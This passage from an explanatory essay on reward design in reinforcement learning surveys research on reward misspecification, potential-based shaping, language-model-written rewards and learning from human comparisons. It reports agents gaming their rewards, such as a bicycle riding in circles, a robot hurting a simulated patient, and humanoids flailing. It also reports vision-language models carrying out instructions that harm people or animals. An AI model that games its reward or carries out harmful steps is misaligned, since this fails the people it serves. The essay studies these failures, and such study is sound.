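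Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a robot may use any random policy, two rewards are safe substitutes only when they rank all policies identically or one of them treats every policy as equally good. This is true even among policies that are close to the best. For a finite set of policies, a safe substitute that differs from the original always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

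The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Reversing the order of one pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce those policies. They add that, with some care, developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. So the result rules out a general guarantee for simplified rewards, but it doesn't mean that any particular one will fail.

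### Stronger agents with the wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens in practice. They wrote nine deliberately wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The rewards had three kinds of fault, each of which could also occur in a kitchen:

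| Fault | Kitchen example | True reward fell as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| The right attributes with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for broken dishes | 1 of 4 |
| A different measure of the same idea | Counting objects on the table instead of judging cleanliness | 3 of 4 |
| The right measure over too small an area | Checking the table but not the floor | 1 of 1 |

The traffic task shows how a larger network can do worse. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars slow from 20 to 18 metres per second to let one in, so that all 20 travel at 18. If the merging car stops instead, the other 19 can continue at 20 and the average is 19, which earns a higher reward even though the stopped car never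 finishes its journey.

In four of the five harmful cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues warn that tests on weaker agents may therefore show little sign of a problem. The wrong reward and the true one were usually positively correlated, so a designer who compared them on ordinary behaviour might have found nothing alarming.

Greater ability didn't always cause harm. In Riverraid, one wrong reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and also earned more points in the real game. Another Riverraid reward, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, did no harm as the network grew, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Nine rewards are too few to estimate how often designers' mistakes would have such effects, especially since the researchers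 made these mistakes on purpose.

### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

Even a designer who could list and weigh everything might be unable to express the result as a standard reward, which scores each step separately. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed this way, such as continuing to move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

Their proof also covers a task with two situations and two actions, in which the agent must use each action exactly once. In a household version, a robot has a red cloth and a blue cloth. It must wipe the table with either cloth, then the floor with the other. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for wiping the table with the red or blue cloth, and R₂ and B₂ the corresponding rewards for wiping the floor.

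- The acceptable plans earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂.
- The unacceptable plans earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂.

The two acceptable totals add up to the same number as the two unacceptable ones, so the designer cannot choose numbers that make each acceptable plan earn more than each unacceptable plan.

The difficulty disappears if the state records which cloth the robot used on the table, because the reward can then penalise using it again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that Abel and colleagues require the reward to use the same description of the state as the environment. Using several reward numbers at each step also gets round the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can always distinguish a chosen set of non-random policies from the rest, although ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only one number.

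Another of Abel and colleagues' results may matter more for household robots. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all, even if the environments share the same states and actions. A manufacturer that doesn't know which kitchen its robot will work in may therefore be unable to write one reward for every customer.

### Working from incomplete instructions

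People also work from incomplete instructions. Someone asked to clear the table will usually leave the guest's plate, though nobody mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with employment and business contracts. A complete contract would state what to do in every situation, but real contracts have gaps, partly because some situations are impossible to observe or prove. People fill these gaps with knowledge from outside the contract, such as law and custom.

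This is a good answer to the claim that a designer must list everything, but it requires a robot that can work out what the designer left unsaid. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns people's customs only from its reward and training, and in 2017 there were few other ways to give it that knowledge. Large models now learn a great deal about household life from text and images.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested whether such models use this knowledge. They built 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. Twelve vision-language models controlled a robot arm in these scenes. The researchers also asked each model, without letting it act, whether the instruction was risky. These are the results for five of the models, averaged over three rewordings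 of each instruction:

| Model | Said it was risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot neither refused for safety reasons nor caused the harm, often because it couldn't do the task. In about half of the harmful episodes across all twelve models, the model's notes never mentioned the danger or the potential victim. Poisoning scenes, which involved actions such as putting medicine within a baby's reach, had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of episodes. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm across all categories from 37.4% to 30.4%.

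Chang and colleagues asked about risk only in the hazardous scenes, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The high figures in that column may overstate how well the models recognise danger. The simulator cannot simulate fire, so it checks only whether a dangerous arrangement occurs, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

The experiment qualifies the concern about stronger agents, though it doesn't test rewards directly. The flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caused less harm than several cheaper models that could also do the tasks. By contrast, three simpler robot policies became more capable and caused more harm after the researchers trained them on harmless demonstrations, because they almost never declined an instruction. Greater ability seems to reduce harm when it includes noticing what the instruction left out.

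A designer today could ask a model to list hazards before writing a reward, so omitted attributes are a smaller problem than they were in 2017. Choosing the weights is still a problem, because listing that a guest might want the plate back doesn't provide a basis for comparing this with a tidy table.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to fill gaps in a reward using information about how the designer tested it. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. It works as follows:

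1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a training environment.
2. A program considers many possible true rewards and calculates how well that behaviour would have scored under each.
3. The program gives more probability to true rewards under which the designer's choice would have been a good one.
4. In a new environment, the robot plans with the whole range of plausible rewards.

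The central assumption, in symbols, is:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training)

The return comes from the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β sets the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer tested the table robot only after the guests had gone home, when no plate had unfinished food on it. The tests cannot show whether removing a plate with unfinished food should earn 10 points, 0 or −50. If the program gave these values equal probability before the tests, it still does afterward. A planner that prepares for the worst case uses −50 and leaves the plate where it is.

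The researchers tested the method on simulated maps of dirt, grass and targets. The designer's reward didn't account for lava, because the training map had none, but lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. The method worked even without a sensor reading that identified lava. It worked less well when the reward relied on a classifier that was trained only on the three familiar types of ground and could mistake lava for a target.

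Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A table robot might likewise avoid touching a new kind of bowl. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the program uses, and it needs a lot of computation even on small maps.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the program must also assume the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. This is a strong assumption, given how often the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour.

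Later researchers tried to make the designer's job easier. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer could write one reward for a family breakfast and another for a dinner party, without having to find weights that suit both. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces a wrong reward to the user's mistaken beliefs about the robot. For example, someone who assumes that the robot can't lift a full glass may not think to penalise spills. The method uses such possible misunderstandings to decide what to ask the user about their original goals.

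## Rewarding partial progress without changing the task

A designer who has decided what to reward must also decide when to give the reward. Giving the table-clearing robot 10 points only when the table is bare matches the task, but the reward is sparse. If the designer shapes the reward by adding a point each time the robot lifts a cup, the robot will probably learn to lift cups much sooner. But it could lift the same cup and put it down over and over, which eventually earns more than clearing the table. Reward shaping can therefore change which behaviour earns the most.

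### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent had to learn both skills at once, and an untrained rider would hardly ever reach the goal by chance. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

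Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, earning about 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap and keeps earning, like the boat in CoastRunners. More training would not help, because circling is the better policy under this reward.

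### A robot arm that flipped a Lego brick

The arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it comes from a study of how to train a robot on a task with several stages. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used a simulated arm with three fingers. It had 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps, to pick up one brick and put it on another. The researchers tried four sets of rewards:

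| Rewarded stages | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking | Nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| The same three, plus rewards that rise smoothly as the arm approaches each brick | The whole task |

The arm received 0.125 points for each step in which its fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 when the bricks were stacked. The arm learned nothing without shaping, and learned the task with it only after the researchers had corrected several mistakes.

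One of them, a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick, led to the flipped brick. Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily forget such conditions because people rarely think of an upside-down brick on the table as stacked.

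In another failed version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. Holding on earns 25 points. A successful stack earns almost 100, but a failed attempt drops the brick and earns nothing more. Trying to stack therefore earns more on average only if it works more than about a quarter of the time, which is rare early in training. Unlike the bicycle's reward, this one still gives the most points for the intended behaviour, but it makes that behaviour harder to discover.

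In a third version, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping. They let a previously trained policy perform the task for a random number of steps, then handed control to the learner. The learner therefore started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper or almost in place, where even an unskilled policy could succeed. With a reward only for stacking, it learned the task in every training run within a million steps, which is less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. The reward still matched the task, but the method needs a person or a policy that can already do most of it.

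### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Each move then earns an added reward:

added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

The potential is similar to height on a hill. A walker who climbs and then returns to the starting point has gained no height, however many times they repeat the walk. Similarly, an agent that makes progress and then undoes it loses the reward it gained from that progress.

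To see why this is safe, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The return discounts later rewards, so the added rewards contribute:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. Every other potential in the middle cancels in the same way, much as the intermediate scores of an Atari game do, and the sum telescopes to:

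γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The expected returns of all policies that start in the same state therefore change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because training seldom finds the best one.

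In a small example adapted from Klassen's slides, a bicycle can stand at A, B, C or D, and the goal comes after D. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. There is no discounting. A naive designer adds 3 points for each move forward from A to B, B to C or C to D. A more careful designer sets the potentials of A, B, C and D to −9, −6, −3 and 0, and that of the goal to 0. The same forward moves then earn 3 extra points, but each move backward loses an extra 3.

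| Route | No shaping | Naive bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| From A straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops between A and B, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the naive bonus, each loop earns a point, so the bicycle scores higher the longer it puts off reaching the goal. With potential-based shaping, the loop lowers the total reward by exactly as much as it did without a bonus. Both routes to the goal gain 9 points, which is −Φ(A), so the direct route still scores 20 points more.

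The γ in the formula keeps a loop from changing the total when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the potential-based rewards for one loop from A to B and back add up to 1.71. But the loop also makes the agent start its journey to the goal two moves later, so the 9 points it collects along the way count for only 7.29. The total is 9 with or without the loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward may make the wrong policy best in some environment if it cannot be written as a difference of potentials. A designer who knows more about the environment may still use such a reward safely. For example, OpenAI's rewards in Dota 2 were not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but they still produced a champion.

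For episodes of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) places only one requirement on the potential, that it be 0 when the episode ends. Suppose the potential for the table robot is −3 for each cup still on the table. If time runs out with one cup left, the designer must count the final potential as 0 instead of −3. A robot that clears half the table then gets the same total from shaping as one that clears all of it. A designer who thinks a half-cleared table is worth something should include that value in the main reward.

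The condition can also mislead an agent early in training. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains, an agent with a negative potential earns a positive reward when it enters a bad final state, because its potential rises to zero. If the bicycle falls over at A and this ends the episode, it gets all 9 points at once. Riding to the goal would have earned the same 9 points, so falling has no overall advantage, but an agent that has never reached the goal cannot have learned this yet.

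### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping will help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates whether a shaping reward is safe from whether it helps, and finds only partial results on whether it helps. One of these results explains shaping as a way to reduce the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward.

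The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from there. After shaping with it, the best action in every state has an expected reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But anyone who could calculate this potential would already have solved the task, so designers have to use estimates. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each attempted move worked 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the potential as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a position ten squares away had a potential of −12.5.

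Some learning algorithms store a guess of the return that each action will lead to and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning in these algorithms as using the potential to set the first guesses. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, while a poor one gives it wrong guesses that it has to correct.

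An obvious choice of potential can be a poor one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes maze experiments in which rewards based on straight-line distance led agents into dead ends. Rewards based on the length of the shortest path worked better. Similarly, a kitchen robot standing across a counter from the sink must first move away from the sink to get around the counter, and a potential based on straight-line distance penalizes that move. Potentials based on the agent's own estimates have helped in some environments and slowed learning in others.

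The theorem also doesn't correct the main reward. The robot that swept the cups onto the floor had an undiscounted return of 8, while the one that carried them to the sink had 6. Potential-based shaping adds the same number to both returns, so the return for sweeping is still 2 higher. In practice, shaping will probably make the robot learn to sweep sooner.

This separation could still be useful with modern AI models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision-language model to supply the potential. The model's errors can slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, even if the potential changes during training. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores directly as the reward, training increased the number of robots that opened the wrong drawer. Using the same scores as a potential could not have made the wrong drawer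 the best choice. But the designer would have needed another way to check that the right drawer was open, and checking for success is the hard part of writing a reward for cleaning a greasy table or making an omelette.

### How experts and beginners write rewards

Most designers don't use potentials. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, say that shaping usually means simple bonuses, such as 0.2 points for picking up a key. People usually adjust the bonuses by trial and error, as nearly all the experts in Booth and colleagues' survey had done.

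In Booth and colleagues' experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, shaping was unnecessary because all the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step the agent wasn't hungry. But 97% of the experts added rewards for other things, and just over half ended up with a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

Many of these rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts had a valid reward, compared with 47% when the corners were opposite. One expert gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and almost nothing for being both. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. If the food is three steps from the water, the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time, compared with 39% if the food is nine steps away. In the second case, the agent does better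 by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 points per step until the episode ends.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, the agent stayed fed for 138,092 steps over a whole training run using one expert's early reward, compared with 1,031 using that expert's final reward.

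The researchers tested every reward with their own standard settings, so the results don't show that the experts chose badly for the algorithms they were using. They do suggest that a reward may stop working when someone changes the algorithm. In a larger experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The participants had only an hour, and most were students, so professional designers with more time might do better.

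Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave a similar job to people who were not AI experts. Participants watched a video of a simple robot task, such as carrying a suitcase across a workspace. They then tried to specify that behaviour in two ways. To set a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To set a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. The researchers expected goals to be easier, since people talk about goals every day. These are the shares of correct answers:

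| Study | Participants | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that also showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts but not actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often included facts in their goals that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put it down by the end. Such a goal is impossible to achieve because that fact conflicts with the others, though a reward can include it as an intermediate step. The mistake suggests that people naturally describe how to do a task as well as how it should end, which may be why the experts added bonuses they didn't need.

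Participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and they found it more demanding.

These results, which Rani and colleagues call preliminary, don't contradict the study of experts. The tasks had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing happened by chance, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop. A beginner therefore could not have made the mistake that sent the bicycle round in circles.

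### Language models that write rewards

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly handed the trial and error to language models. The method that started this, *Eureka* (2023), works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulator.
2. It writes several reward functions as short programs.
3. A computer trains a separate policy with each one.
4. A program measures how well each policy performs the task and keeps the best reward.
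5. The language model receives a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes a new set of rewards.

With GPT-4 as the language model, Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one collection of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in another, which involved skilful hand movements. Some of Eureka's best rewards had little in common with the human ones.

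This is strong evidence that a program can find good shaping rewards, but step 4 requires another program that can already measure success. Eureka mainly helps when a reward is correct but hard to learn from. It doesn't provide a way to recognise a clean table.

The measure of success can also be too crude. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka's rewards produced robots that threw or kicked it there. Because the package reached the target, the success rate gave the language model no sign that the rewards needed changing.

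Their own method adds a vision-language model to evaluate videos of each policy. It divides the instruction into stages, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it, and scores each stage separately. The language model then revises the reward to correct whatever went wrong. The resulting robots succeeded about as often as Eureka's and, according to another AI model's ratings, followed the instructions more closely. The second result therefore depends on how well such models evaluate videos.

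Wang and colleagues used small grid worlds to study why rewards from language models fail. The two main faults were "reward flooding", in which bonuses for partial progress add up until the agent can score highly without finishing the task, and the language model's misunderstanding of the information the simulator provides. They trained a policy briefly, checked it for signs of these faults and asked the language model to fix them. In a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%.

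The improvement may have come more from warning the language model about known faults than from checking its rewards afterward. When the researchers gave the model the same list of faults from the start, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from later corrections. Shaping also didn't help when the agent could already learn without it. In a smaller version of the key task, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with no shaping and 85.3% with a language model's first attempt at a shaping reward. Wang and colleagues point out that none of these rewards had to be potential-based, so none was guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

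### When the benchmark's own reward is at fault

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six of these methods under the same conditions. It tests each on simulated robots, using the same language model to write the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods performed similarly to one another.

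The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped: keeping the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, summarising the feedback, ranking rewards by task success, and showing the language model its last four exchanges. They combined a few simple choices into two methods that outperformed the six. Improvement shrank in later rounds, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of a sum it had already written.

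Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of the trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. If the benchmark's scores were reliable, the ratings should have risen and fallen with them. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and the average of each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
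|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: an arm that opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo: simple bodies that run, hop, balance or reach | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax: a robot that cares for a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid that walks and crawls | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. In the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. The kitchen camera had the same problem, and the benchmark's score is probably more reliable here. With the humanoids, people could see that the robot wasn't walking, but the benchmark gave it points for staying upright and moving forward.

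Of the 67 walking and crawling policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies. A robot could therefore earn the walking reward without walking as a person would.

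The most worrying case was a robot that scratched a simulated patient's itch in the Assistax benchmark. It scored well on the main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The robot did poorly on Assistax's separate measure of patient preferences, so a designer who checked both scores would have noticed the problem. Someone who only watched the video might have missed it, because force is hard to see.

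The study used only two raters, both of whom helped write it, though they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well about whether a robot had finished its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A larger group might judge some clips differently, but would probably judge the clips of flailing robots the same way.

These results support Christiano and colleagues' third premise, that a simple reward will often produce behaviour that earns points without satisfying the person, but they are weaker evidence about how often this happens. The raters considered the task essentially complete in 75 clips, and the robot's manner seemed clearly unnatural in only 11 of those. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so these counts don't estimate how often rewards fail, and a video can hide faults such as excessive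 force. Still, many of the clips show a robot doing what the designer wanted in roughly the way a person would expect, mostly on the simpler tasks with an arm.

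## Learning the reward from human comparisons

The people who rated the clips of flailing humanoids could see without a formula that the robots weren't walking properly. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method uses judgements of this kind to train a reward model.

### What people can recognise

The fourth premise of the 2017 argument describes a task for which nobody can write a rule that scores the robot's behaviour and nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour for it to copy, but a person watching the robot can tell good behaviour from bad.

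Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already made this point in 2012, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, and added that a person may be able to say which of two attempts comes closer to the goal. This matters because an untrained robot produces only bad attempts, so a person who could only approve finished work would have no feedback to give for a long time.

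Researchers have given several reasons why a person might be unable to demonstrate a task. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) mention robots with more motors than anyone can control through a simple interface, and tasks such as flying a simulated helicopter, which a person could demonstrate only after becoming an expert. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) give the example of robot swarms, where a designer may know how the whole swarm should behave but not what any single robot should do.

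This premise is more convincing for backflips than for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which most people can do. Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's, which is hard to demonstrate. Comparisons could still help in a kitchen, for instance if someone cooks well by hand but clumsily when operating a robot by remote control.

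### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration contains a lot of information, but it doesn't determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and looked for a reward function under which that was true. They found that a large set of reward functions usually fits. A reward of 0 for everything always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

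For example, if the robot that clears dishes loses 1 point per second, careful handling is best whenever the penalty for a broken dish is more than 30 points. A demonstration of careful handling therefore shows that the penalty is above 30, but not whether it is 40 or 4,000. The difference would matter if the robot later had to choose between breaking a dish and spending five minutes (300 points) to save it.

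Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also favoured simple rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These are sensible ways to choose a reward, but they add no information about what the person wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of the best behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

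Inverse reinforcement learning can still spare the designer from deciding how to weigh one consideration against another. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example of a task where this trade-off is hard to write down. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and infers the weights from an expert's driving, so somebody has to list the features first.

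### Learning from ratings

In Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, a person only has to watch the agent and press one key to approve or another to disapprove. A program learns to predict how the person would respond to each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, this agent does not try to maximise the total approval it will receive in future. Knox and Stone assume that the person has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a distant reward.

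Nine people used ratings to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The best conventional methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games.

Ratings are also hard to match to specific actions when an agent acts quickly. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action separately. The program therefore spread the credit from each rating, given by a key press, over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

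Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. A move that earned approval in the first game might then earn none in the fifth. Similarly, tasters' scores for the Cambridge omelettes depended on what they had eaten before.

### Early work on comparisons

A person can compare two attempts at a task without scoring them on a fixed scale. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tried learning from such comparisons with a robot in a maze and with two robots that interacted. In their 2012 version, the agent shows an expert a new attempt, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. A program then updates its estimate of what the expert likes and chooses the next policy to show.

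Akrour and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 attempts, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with a complete expert demonstration. Each answer was just yes or no, so the method needed very little information.

However, a program gave the answers. In the cancer task, for example, it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson and colleagues also used a program as their expert, although they designed their questions for people. They asked it to compare short clips that began in the same state, which they thought would be easier to judge than whole attempts. These studies show that a few consistent answers can be enough, but they didn't test whether people give consistent answers.

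Researchers had also used comparisons to train physical robots before 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues (2014) programmed a Nao, a small humanoid, in *Programming by Feedback*, using a method that allowed for unreliable judgements from the user. But according to Christiano and colleagues, the tasks in this line of work had at most four continuous dimensions or were small and discrete, and the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had written by hand.

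### How the 2017 method works

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use comparisons with large neural networks, which learn from far more experience than a person can watch. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model assigns a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
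2. A program selects pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A program adjusts the reward model so that its rewards fit the person's answers.

The clips last 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari games. The processes run asynchronously, so the reward model changes while the policy is learning from it.

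To train the reward model, the researchers needed a way to turn rewards into a predicted answer. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps in clip 1, and R₂ the sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

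If the sums are 2 and 1, P₁ = e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters. The answers therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the researchers shift and rescale the model's rewards before the policy uses them.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is much better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. The prediction in the example becomes:

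0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 71%

Training then minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂]

The sum covers all the comparisons, and P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The program discards comparisons that the person couldn't judge. If P₁ is 71%, the loss is about 0.35 when the person chose clip 1 and 1.23 when they chose clip 2. In the second case, training changes the network to give clip 2 more reward and clip 1 less.

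The allowance for random answers has the largest effect when the model's prediction is confident. If the sums are 20 and 0 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is about 20 without the allowance and about 3 with it. Without the allowance, a few such mistakes could distort the whole reward function.

People compare whole clips, so the reward model has to infer from many comparisons which steps were good. If people usually prefer clips in which a robot pushes off strongly with its leg, whatever else happens in them, the model can fit those choices by giving the push a higher reward.

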